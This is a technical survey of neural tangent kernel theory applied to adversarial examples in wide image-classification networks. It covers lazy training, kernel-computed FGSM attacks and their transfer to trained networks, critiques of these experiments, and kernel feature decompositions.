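# Neural tangent kernel analyses of adversarial vulnerability in wide networks

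## Wide networks as kernel machines

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, bounded amount so that an otherwise accurate model gets it wrong. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training produces models with this weakness. The question is hard partly because training sets a network's weights through a long nonlinear search, and no simple expression links the training data to the network's predictions.

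Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that gradient descent turns a network into a kernel method as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. A kernel method compares a new input with every training input using a fixed similarity function, the kernel, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Here the kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which depends only on the architecture and the scale of the random starting weights. The trained predictor then has a closed form, so one can differentiate it with respect to the input, compute an attack from it, or prove how steep it has to be. Most networks in practical use are some way from this limit, so how far each result applies to them is a separate question.

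### Attacks and their budgets

An attack's budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation it may make, measured in a chosen norm. The maximum norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm measures the length of the whole perturbation. The two can differ greatly in high dimension, because a perturbation that changes all $d$ coordinates by $\epsilon$ has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, $d$ is 3,072, so the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to about 1.7.

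The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. That is usually an intractable problem, so attackers linearize. To first order the loss changes by $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under the maximum norm the best choice pushes every coordinate the full distance, in the direction given by the sign of $g$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, write as

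$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\bigr).$$

The gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $g$. If those entries are all of order one, the gain grows in proportion to the dimension. One of the earliest explanations of adversarial examples was that many tiny changes to the input add up in this way. Under a Euclidean budget, the best first-order perturbation points along $g$, and the gain is $\epsilon$ times the length of $g$.

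Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It moves a short distance $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient, recomputes the gradient there, and projects back onto the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original input whenever it has left it. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, a set of summer-school lecture notes, give typical settings: for the handwritten digits of MNIST a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01, for CIFAR-10 a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of 2/255. These are enough to wreck the predictions of a normally trained model. (Their printed formula centres the ball on the current iterate, which must be a slip, since the perturbation could then grow with the number of steps.)

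The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples and recomputing them as the model changes. In symbols, it replaces the ordinary loss by a worst case:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In practice one alternates a descent step on the weights $\theta$ with ascent steps on $\delta$.

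### From weights to a kernel

Take a network $f(x;\theta)$ with a single output, training inputs $X=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and labels $y$. Near the initial weights $\theta_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input $x$, so the analysis below does not assume that the network is a linear function of the image.

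Now let the weights follow gradient descent on the squared loss, in steps so small that one can treat time as continuous. The weights change at the rate $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \Theta(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

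An error at training point $x_i$ moves the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the NTK, $\Theta(x,x_i)$. This relation is exact for a network of any width, but it is not very useful because $\Theta$ changes with the weights.

Width removes that dependence, as a network with one hidden layer shows. Let $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$ is the ReLU activation, the $w_r$ start as Gaussian random vectors, and the output weights $a_r=\pm1$ stay frozen. If every $w_r$ moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ and the effects add up, the output changes by $m\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$, which is of order one and enough to fit the labels. For this network, the kernel depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. A neuron can switch on or off at $x_i$ only if $w_r\cdot x_i$ started within about $1/\sqrt m$ of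 zero, which is true of a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ of the neurons. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to prove that the Gram matrix, which holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, differs from its infinite-width limit by order $1/\sqrt m$ at initialization and moves by no more than that order however long training lasts.

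Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers networks of any depth, but only for finite training time and smooth activations. This formally excludes ReLU, though they did not think the restriction essential. Du and colleagues cover ReLU and unlimited training time, but only for one hidden layer, and they require a width of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. With a thousand training images, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$. Experiments give much better results than the proofs imply. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for $2^{17}$ steps. They found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly as one over the width, faster than their bound guarantees.

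### The regression formula and its conditions

With $\Theta$ fixed, the equation for $f$ is linear and has the solution

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\bigr)\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr).$$

As $t$ grows the exponential vanishes and leaves

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y+\Bigl[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Bigr].$$

The term in front is kernel regression without a penalty. It interpolates: it fits every training label exactly, noise included.

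The bracket is what remains of the network's random output at initialization. It is zero at the training points, but elsewhere, as Jacot and colleagues note, it is a Gaussian random function centred on zero that differs from one random seed to the next. Theorists who study only average error can often ignore it. It matters more for attacks, because an attack moves the input away from the data and exploits the slope of the whole function, including the bracket. To remove it, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, either start the neurons in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so that the initial output cancels exactly, or subtract the initial network from the trained one. Tsilivis and Kempe often do the latter, comparing the kernel's prediction with $f-f_0$.

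The formula requires three conditions. First, the learning rate must be small. Lee and colleagues prove that below a threshold learning rate, the trajectory of a wide network stays within order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ of its linearization. Second, the closed form requires the squared loss, although the linearization also holds for other losses. Third, and most easily overlooked, the model must have the right scale.

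Chizat and colleagues made the role of scale explicit. They use the term lazy training for any training in which the model stays close to its linearization around the starting point, and they show that width is only one route to it. Their criterion for the squared loss is

$$\|f_0-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ are the first and second derivatives of the model in its weights. In words, the loss must fall a long way before the first derivative has had time to change. Multiply the model's output by a large constant while keeping the initial output near zero, and the left side shrinks in proportion, so that almost any differentiable model becomes lazy. Conversely, an infinitely wide two-layer network with prefactor $1/m$ in place of $1/\sqrt m$ does not become lazy at all. Its neurons keep moving, in what theorists call the mean-field limit.

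Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, assume small initial weights to reach the kernel limit. This appears to conflict with the finding by Chizat and colleagues that large initial weights make a network lazy. But the small weights serve only to keep the initial output negligible, and Arora and colleagues compensate for them with greater width, which in their theorem must grow as the inverse square of the initialization scale.

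*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) restates the limit as uniform convergence of the wide network to the kernel predictor. An adversarial analysis needs this uniformity because an attacker picks the worst point near each input, so closeness at typical points is not enough. If the two functions differ by at most $\tau$ everywhere, their worst outputs within any perturbation budget also differ by at most $\tau$. Their gradients can still be quite different, because a small difference between the functions can change rapidly with the input, so claims about gradients need a separate argument.

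### The two-layer ReLU kernel

For the two-layer network above, with frozen output weights and inputs of unit length, the limiting kernel is short enough to compute by hand. Arora and colleagues give it as

$$\Theta(x,x')=x\cdot x'\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x\cdot x')}{2\pi}.$$

The fraction is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. At 0 degrees the two vectors coincide, half the neurons are active on them, the inner product is 1, and the kernel is 1/2. At 90 degrees a quarter of the neurons are active on both, but the inner product is 0, so the kernel is 0. At 180 degrees the kernel is also 0, because no neuron is active on both $x$ and $-x$, and an error at $x$ does not change the prediction at $-x$. Between 90 and 180 degrees the kernel is slightly negative (−1/12 at 120 degrees). Near 0 degrees it falls approximately linearly, as $\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}$ for an angle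 of $\theta$ radians, so the predictor generally has a kink at each training input.

### Large eigenvalues first

The Gram matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ has orthonormal eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every training point, and the label vector $y$ is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors. If the network's output starts at zero, the part of $y$ along $v_i$ that it has yet to fit at time $t$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}(v_i\cdot y)$, so the network fits the parts with larger eigenvalues faster.

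For example, two training points 10 degrees apart have a kernel value of 0.465 under the formula above, so their Gram matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.465 off it. Its eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.965, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.035. The network therefore fits the points about 28 times faster if they share a label than if they have opposite labels. The inverse Gram matrix divides each component of the labels by its eigenvalue, so components with small eigenvalues also get large coefficients in the final predictor. If both labels are 1, each training point gets a weight of about 1.04. If the labels are +1 and −1, the weights are about +29 and −29, and the predictor has to swing from +1 to −1 within 10 degrees.

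On real data, the kernel has many different eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading three for 512 MNIST digits, using a network 10,000 neurons wide, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first is much larger because its component is nearly a constant function, and the second component takes about 42 times as long to fit. Arora and colleagues found that, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. That explains why networks fit random labels so slowly. It also suggests stopping training early, which keeps the top components and leaves the rest, often the noisier ones, largely unfitted. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each eigenvector's contribution to the predictor as a separate feature of the kernel, which may or may not withstand attack.

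### Kernel regime, random features, feature learning

Training is in the kernel regime when the weights move so little that the regression formula describes the outcome. A random features model, a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer and trained output weights, also gives a kernel predictor. It is linear in its trainable weights at any width, so showing this doesn't require an infinite-width limit.

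Training only the output layer and training only the first layer give different kernels. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) writes the Gram matrix of a two-layer network with both layers trained as a sum of two parts. The output weights contribute averages of $\sigma(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x')$, which form the random features kernel. The first-layer weights contribute averages of $a_r^2\,(x\cdot x')\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x')$, which form the kernel of the previous example. Du and colleagues point out that training either layer alone can bring the training error to zero, but that the resulting functions differ. Since an attack depends on how a function behaves between the data points, a robustness result for one kernel does not automatically hold for the other. The term "random feature model" is also ambiguous, because Chizat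 and colleagues use it for the linearized two-layer network itself, with its gradients at initialization as the features.

In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change the network's internal representation and therefore its empirical NTK (the same inner product of gradients, computed for an actual finite network at a given moment). Chizat and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lose without this change. They trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the output scaled up by $10^7$ to force lazy training. Lazy training reduced test accuracy from 89.7 to 61.7 percent for the VGG-11 network and from 91.0 to 56.7 percent for the ResNet, while older methods with fixed features had reached 82 to 84 percent.

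These figures probably overstate how much accuracy lazy training loses. The lazy networks reached only 61 and 55 percent accuracy on their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. They also cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4 percent. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between finite networks, including a wide residual network, and their linearizations. The two findings are compatible because a wide network follows its kernel when trained gently, but people mostly don't train networks that way when they want accuracy.

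### Three measures of vulnerability

Work on the NTK and robustness uses three yardsticks, and a result in one need not translate into another.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a specific attack of a given size. Experimenters report it because they can measure it, but a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Adversarial risk is the expected error when each test input moves to the worst point within radius $r$:

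$$R_r(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell\bigl(f(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

It is the quantity that adversarial training is meant to minimize. Its definition does not depend on any particular attack, and statisticians usually use it with the squared loss.

Gradient energy is $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$, the average squared length of the predictor's gradient with respect to its input. To first order, the worst Euclidean perturbation of length $r$ changes the output by $r\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, so gradient energy times $r^2$ approximates the mean squared change under attack. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, uses the square root of gradient energy. An alternative is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, but that slope can occur in a region with no data. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different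 Learning Regimes* (2022) argues against using the Lipschitz constant.

Scaling down a classifier's output can change its gradient energy and adversarial risk without changing its robust accuracy. Let $g$ be any classifier for labels ±1 that predicts the class from the sign of its output. Multiplying the output by $c=0.01$ changes no signs, so robust accuracy stays the same. Gradient energy falls by a factor of 10,000, which suggests a much more robust predictor, but adversarial risk under the squared loss ends up close to 1, the risk of always outputting 0. A network that starts from zero output and has trained only briefly is a flat predictor of this kind. Comparing gradient energies is therefore fair only between predictors that fit the labels about equally well.

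Gradient energy can also be zero when adversarial risk is high. Suppose two inputs lie on a line at −0.1 and +0.1, with labels −1 and +1, and the predictor equals −1 below −0.05 and +1 above +0.05, with a steep ramp in between. The gradient at both inputs is zero, so the gradient energy is zero. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, however, an adversary can move each input onto the other, which gives an adversarial risk of 4 and no correct answers. FGSM would miss this attack because it leaves an input in place when the gradient is zero, so the measured robust accuracy would be 100 percent. Whether a label flips depends on the distance to the decision boundary. Where the predictor is close to linear, that distance is about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$. Rescaling the output does not change this ratio, and gradient energy alone does not determine it.

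## Experiments that attack networks through their kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel predictor's gradient with respect to the input to compute adversarial examples without training a network, then tested them on finite-width networks. This tests the theory more strictly than comparing test accuracies, because two models can make the same prediction on every test image and still have gradients that point in different directions.

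### The attack formula

For two classes labelled +1 and −1 and an initial output of zero, one can write the regression formula as a weighted sum over the training points:

$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\bigr)\,y.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$, so differentiating with respect to the input affects only the kernel function:

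$$\nabla f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i).$$

To turn the slope into an attack, one needs a loss to increase. Tsilivis and Kempe pass the output through the sigmoid $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns it into a probability for class +1, and use the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss is $(s(f_t(x))-\hat y)\,\nabla f_t(x)$, where $\hat y$ is 1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1. Since $s$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor in front is negative for class +1 and positive for class −1, whatever the output. FGSM keeps only signs, which leaves

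$$\tilde x = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla f_t(x)\bigr).$$

The attack lowers the output for inputs of class +1 and raises it for inputs of class −1. Tsilivis and Kempe call it the optimal one-step attack. It is optimal for the linear approximation at $x$, but if the predictor is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, a single step may miss a more damaging perturbation.

Training uses the squared loss, but an attack that maximizes this loss can fail. The loss gradient is proportional to $(f_t(x)-y)\,\nabla f_t(x)$, and $f_t(x)-y$ changes sign when the output overshoots the label. If the output is 1.2 and the label is +1, the attacker pushes the output further up and never changes the class. An attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy instead always steps towards the decision boundary.

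With more than two classes, the predictor has one output per class. The cross-entropy attack lowers the correct output and raises each of the others in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive versions without the cross-entropy, such as one that pushes towards the wrong class that is easiest to raise relative to the correct one, but they saw little difference in practice.

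### A worked case with two training points

The formula for the two-layer ReLU kernel also works for inputs without unit length if the angle between the inputs replaces $\arccos(x\cdot x')$. Suppose the two training points are $(1,0)$, with label +1, and $(0,1)$, with label −1. They are at right angles, so the kernel between them is 0, and the kernel of each with itself is 1/2. The Gram matrix is therefore half the identity, and the weights at the end of training are $\alpha=(2,-2)$. The test point is $(0.6, 0.5)$, and its true label is +1.

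| Training point | Weight | Angle to test point | Kernel value | Gradient of the kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +2 | 39.8° | 0.234 | (0.468, −0.094) |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 50.2° | 0.180 | (−0.065, 0.439) |

The output is $2\times0.2337-2\times0.1803\approx0.107$, so the predictor predicts the correct label. Adding the gradients with the same weights gives an output gradient of about $(1.066,-1.066)$. The attack therefore moves the point to $(0.6-\epsilon,\,0.5+\epsilon)$. To first order, the output becomes $0.107-2.13\,\epsilon$, which reaches zero when $\epsilon$ is about 0.05.

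The exact answer is also 0.05. The two training points are mirror images with opposite labels, so the decision boundary is the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, and the attack reaches it at $(0.55, 0.55)$. With a budget of 0.06, the point moves to $(0.54, 0.56)$, where the output is −0.021 and the predicted label flips.

In two dimensions, this change in prediction is reasonable because the moved point is closer to $(0,1)$. The same arithmetic gives stranger results in high dimension. On a CIFAR-10 image, at the usual budget, an attacker can lower an output from 1 to 0 if the absolute slopes add up to about 32, an average of only 0.01 per input value.

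### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the training inputs, their labels, and enough information about the architecture and initialization to write down the kernel. Knowing roughly how long training lasted also helps, although the formula for $t\to\infty$ covers a network trained to convergence. The attacker does not need the trained weights, the network's outputs, or a trained substitute network. Tsilivis and Kempe add that the sign of the kernel's prediction can replace the test input's true label, since only inputs that the network classifies correctly are worth attacking.

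Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can read the weights, and black-box if not. Black-box attackers usually query the target many times or train a substitute network and attack that. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* describes a stricter setting from earlier work, called NoBox, in which the attacker may not query the target and has only a reference dataset drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The kernel attack also makes no queries, but Tsilivis and Kempe gave it the target's exact training set and architecture.

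Someone with all of that could train a copy of the network and attack the copy, so using the kernel saves little more than a training run. The attack is more interesting as evidence about where vulnerability comes from. If it works, the weak points of a lazily trained network follow from the data and the architecture, and one can calculate them before training starts.

### Kernel attacks on trained networks

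Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on the two-layer ReLU network whose kernel the worked case uses, at widths of 1,000 and 10,000. They trained networks either to recognize all ten MNIST digits, using the full training set, or to tell cars from airplanes, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They minimized the squared loss by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100,000 epochs. For each dataset they trained three networks from different random seeds. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

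One of the two adjustments needed to compare the network with the kernel was to subtract the network's initial output $f_0$. The first-layer weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01, so for an image vector of norm 10, $f_0$ is typically only about 0.07. But each of the 784 entries of its input gradient is typically about 0.007, and to first order an FGSM step of 0.3 against $f_0$ alone would change the output by about 1.3, more than the gap between the target values 0 and 1. Comparing the kernel with $f-f_0$ is therefore a clean test of the theory. The deployed network, however, is $f$, which includes the sensitivity inherited from initialization, and the kernel attack cannot account for that random part.

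The other adjustment converted training epochs into the formula's time variable $t$. Tsilivis and Kempe matched epoch 1,000 to a value of $t$ by hand and scaled all other epochs in proportion, as the formula implies. In principle, the learning rate and the normalization of the loss determine the conversion factor, and calculating it from them would have been a stricter test than fitting it.

Tsilivis and Kempe then measured the cosine similarity between the network's loss gradient and the kernel's, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For comparison, two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. In their MNIST plots, the similarity lies roughly between 0.7 and 1 from epoch 100 to epoch 100,000, and they report very strong alignment throughout training on CIFAR-10 as well. The random seed made little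 difference.

Adversarial examples computed from the kernel also worked against the networks. On CIFAR-10, they lowered accuracy about as much as FGSM examples computed from the network itself at each stage of training, and by the end robust accuracy was 0 percent under either attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy never exceeded about 2 percent.

An attack computed from the kernel can probably succeed even when its gradient only roughly matches the network's. If the entries of the two gradients behave like Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, their signs agree in a fraction $1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the pixels, and a step computed from the kernel has $\rho$ times the first-order effect of a step computed from the network itself. At $\rho = 0.7$, about three quarters of the signs agree and the attack keeps 70 percent of its strength. With a budget of 0.3, it then does about as much damage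 as the network's own attack with a budget of 0.21, which is probably still far more than a network of this kind can withstand.

The MNIST accuracy curves are weak evidence because a much worse attack might also have brought accuracy close to zero. The gradient similarities are stronger evidence, and so are the CIFAR-10 curves, which track each other while accuracy is still falling. A comparison with an attack from an unrelated model trained on the same data, such as a linear classifier, would have helped. If that model's adversarial examples had worked equally well, we could learn little about the NTK in particular from the drop in accuracy.

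### Attacks in both directions

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They used the empirical NTK to build surrogates, simpler models meant to imitate a network closely enough to explain its predictions. The surrogates did well on ordinary test data. On CIFAR-10, a linear model built on a version of this kernel came within about 0.3 percentage points of the 93 percent accuracy of ResNet18, an image network.

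Engel and colleagues ran their attack tests on a smaller problem, telling the digits 7 and 1 apart. They trained networks, computed each network's NTK, and used it to train a support vector machine, a kernel classifier that fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They attacked the networks and the support vector machines directly, then tested each model on the adversarial examples made for its counterpart. They also exchanged adversarial examples between independently trained models, averaging over nine others in each case, and repeated everything in ten trials.

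The attack on the support vector machine is awkward to compute because the empirical NTK is built from gradients of the network with respect to its weights, and the attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to the input. For ReLU units, the second derivative of the activation is zero or undefined everywhere, so Engel and colleagues used smooth sigmoid units.

Engel and colleagues found that the support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks they came from. Under several kinds of attack, the errors of the two models also grew differently as the attack budget increased. They list the surrogate's failure to reproduce the network's behaviour under gradient-based attacks as a limitation of their method.

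Engel and colleagues also dispute how Tsilivis and Kempe read their own results. They point out that the gradient similarity declines during training and conclude that the NTK limit is not a good surrogate for a network under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe describe the same curves as very strong alignment. The similarity starts near 1 and declines but remains far above chance, so both descriptions are accurate. One plausible reason for the decline is that the components with small eigenvalues come last, and their large coefficients magnify small differences between the finite network's kernel and its limit.

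The disagreement matters less for fooling the network than for predicting the perturbation budget at which it fails, since a rough direction is enough to fool it when the budget is large. The budget at which it fails depends on the length of the gradient and the size of the output, and cosine similarity measures neither. A kernel model could therefore have exactly the right gradient direction and still fail at a perturbation several times smaller than the network would.

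The two experiments also differ in nearly every respect that affects laziness:

| | Tsilivis and Kempe | Engel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Infinite-width formula | Empirical NTK of each trained network |
| Kernel method | Regression | Support vector machine |
| Network | One hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 ReLU units | Three layers of 100 sigmoid units |
| Training | Gradient descent on all data at once, squared loss | AdamW in batches of 64, cross-entropy |
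| Task | Ten digits; car against airplane | 7 against 1 |
| Attack | FGSM | PGD with 7 steps |

Kernel theory does not predict that the networks and kernel models of Engel and colleagues should match. The networks were narrow, and AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, so even a very wide network trained with it would not follow the ordinary NTK. When the kernel changes during training, the exact correspondence with a kernel method involves a sum of the kernels at every training step, as Engel and colleagues note, but they used only the final kernel. A support vector machine also places its boundary differently from a regression. Their result therefore does not contradict the transfer experiment. It shows that agreement on clean data does not guarantee agreement under attack, which is a reason not to use a kernel to estimate how robust an ordinary network is.

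### How widely the attacks transfer

In their survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) make the largest claim about NTK-based attacks, that they transfer strongly among models, including to models of a different type from the one that produced them. They suggest that the kernel itself may be responsible for this transfer, and they describe the perturbations of Tsilivis and Kempe as nearly as effective as PGD.

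There is little evidence for this. Most of Hapuarachchi and Xiong's survey concerns a different threat, in which an attacker uses the NTK to alter training data so that networks trained on it perform badly on clean inputs. For attacks at test time, they cite only an earlier manuscript by Tsilivis and Kempe and add no experiment. The transfer experiment in the published version of that manuscript compares the kernel attack with FGSM, and every target network has the architecture from which the kernel was derived. Tsilivis and Kempe are more cautious than the survey, saying that kernel attacks may be as effective as white-box ones and that this needs a thorough study across architectures, kernels and datasets.

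The experiment shows that attacks computed from a kernel transfer to wide networks with one hidden layer, on two small image tasks, when the initial output is removed and training is slow enough to stay in the lazy regime. To show that the attacks also transfer between architectures, an experiment would need to use one network's kernel to attack a network with a different architecture. To show that they work on practical networks, it would need to attack networks trained for accuracy.

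These experiments are hard to scale. The memory needed for the Gram matrix grows with the square of the dataset size. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 20 gigabytes for 50,000 MNIST images and would take 8 terabytes for a million images. Solving directly for the weights $\alpha$ takes time that grows with the cube of the dataset size. This is done only once, and each new attack is then a single weighted sum over the training set, but the attacker also needs the derivative of the kernel with respect to the input. Tsilivis and Kempe say they limited their study of individual kernel components to fairly simple models because these derivatives are computationally demanding.

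Empirical kernels take even more computation, because each entry is an inner product over all the weights of a network. Engel and colleagues needed 389 hours on one A100 graphics processor for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and 1,200 hours for the language model BERT-base on a small grammar dataset, even though their version of the kernel leaves out interactions between different output classes. Randomly projecting the gradients onto 10,240 dimensions cut these times to 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base. But they used these large kernels for explanation, and whether the projected kernels are accurate enough for attacks remains an open question.

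### Why attacks transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. The transfer experiment suggests why this happens under lazy training. Once $f_0$ is removed, wide networks with the same architecture and training data approximate the same kernel predictor, whatever their random seed, so they have nearly the same input gradients and weak points. Tsilivis and Kempe observed that the loss gradients of differently seeded networks were close together, with the kernel's gradient at the centre.

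Suppose each network's gradient is the kernel's gradient plus an independent random deviation. If each network's gradient has similarity $\rho$ to the kernel's, two networks' gradients should have similarity of about $\rho^2$ to each other, which is easy to check. For example, $\rho=0.9$ gives 0.81 and $\rho=0.7$ gives only 0.49. The kernel should therefore be a better source of attacks than a trained copy of the target, and averaging the gradients of many copies should give a closer approximation to the kernel's gradient. If the copies' gradients were more similar to each other than to the kernel's, the copies would have to share some finite-width effect that the limit leaves out.

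Among lazily trained networks, attacks should transfer less well the larger the initial output $f_0$ is relative to the trained part. The initial output gives each network its own random slope, and exploiting that slope in one network does not help an attacker against another. The experiment could not show this effect because Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted $f_0$.

Transfer between different architectures needs a further argument, because their kernels differ. For fully connected networks of different depths, Tsilivis and Kempe tentatively suggest that the predictors may have similar gradients, because the kernel of a network with $l$ layers is a fairly simple function of the corresponding expressions for $l-1$ layers. One could test this without training anything, by comparing the gradients of both kernel predictors on the same images.

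For networks that learn features, the explanation is incomplete at best, because their final kernels depend on the data and the path of training. Two such networks share weak points only if their kernels change in similar ways, or if the data contain patterns that almost any accurate model learns and that a small perturbation can reverse. The NTK at initialization does not show which of these is the case.

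## Experiments on robust and non-robust kernel features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that predictive but fragile patterns in the data are a central cause of adversarial examples. On their account, a perturbation fools a network by altering a pattern that predicts the label but that people do not notice. For a kernel predictor, one can write candidate patterns as explicit functions and attack them one at a time.

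### The evidence for predictive but fragile patterns

The better known of their two experiments trains a classifier on images whose labels all look wrong. For each training image, the experimenter picks a wrong target class and perturbs the image to raise the probability that an already trained network gives to that class. The experimenter then labels the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture that people still see as a horse is labeled "cat". A new network trains from scratch on these images alone and is then tested on ordinary images with correct labels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, quote test accuracies of 92 percent on MNIST, 54 percent on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 77 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 percent for guessing on each.

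If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned to recognize real cats from them. Some information may come from other sources. For example, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, mention a frog picture relabelled "horse" that happens to have a horse in the background. But such accidents are surely too rare to produce 77 percent.

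The other experiment is meant to remove the fragile patterns from the data. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. One starts from noise and adjusts the input until its representation in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network nearly matches that of a given training image. The new image should then contain only what the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on such images gives a classifier with some robust accuracy.

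The robustness gained from training on this version of CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Singh and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on it and measured 9.6 percent robust accuracy under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, compared with 0.4 percent after training on the original images. With the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the figures barely differed, at 1.3 and 1.0 percent. The robust network used to make the images had been trained against a Euclidean budget of only 0.25, so one would not expect protection against much larger perturbations.

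Neither experiment isolates a single fragile pattern. For that one needs a definition of a feature and a way to list the features of a given model. Tsilivis and Kempe call any function of the input a feature and judge it as a classifier, by its accuracy with and without an attack. (Ilyas and colleagues used correlation with the label instead.)

### Splitting the predictor and the attack

The converged kernel predictor is a sum of one function for each eigenvector $v_i$ of the Gram matrix. With two classes and zero initial output, these kernel features are

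$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{v_i\cdot y}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i,\qquad f_\infty(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x).$$

The labels affect each feature only through the number $v_i\cdot y$, which sets the feature's scale and sign. The training inputs and the kernel determine its shape.

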